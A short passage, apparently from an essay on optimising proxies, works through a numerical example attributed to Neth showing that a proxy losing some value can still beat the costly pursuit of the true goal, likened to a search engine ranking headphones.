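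Even a proxy that fails in the long run may be the best choice available. In Neth's example, the best possible total is about 6.6, and maximising the proxy gives 4.25, about 2.4 less. If finding and pursuing the true goal would reduce the total by 3, the proxy is the better choice, even though it loses more than a third of the value. A search engine faces much the same choice if the alternative to a proxy is buying and testing every pair of headphones.
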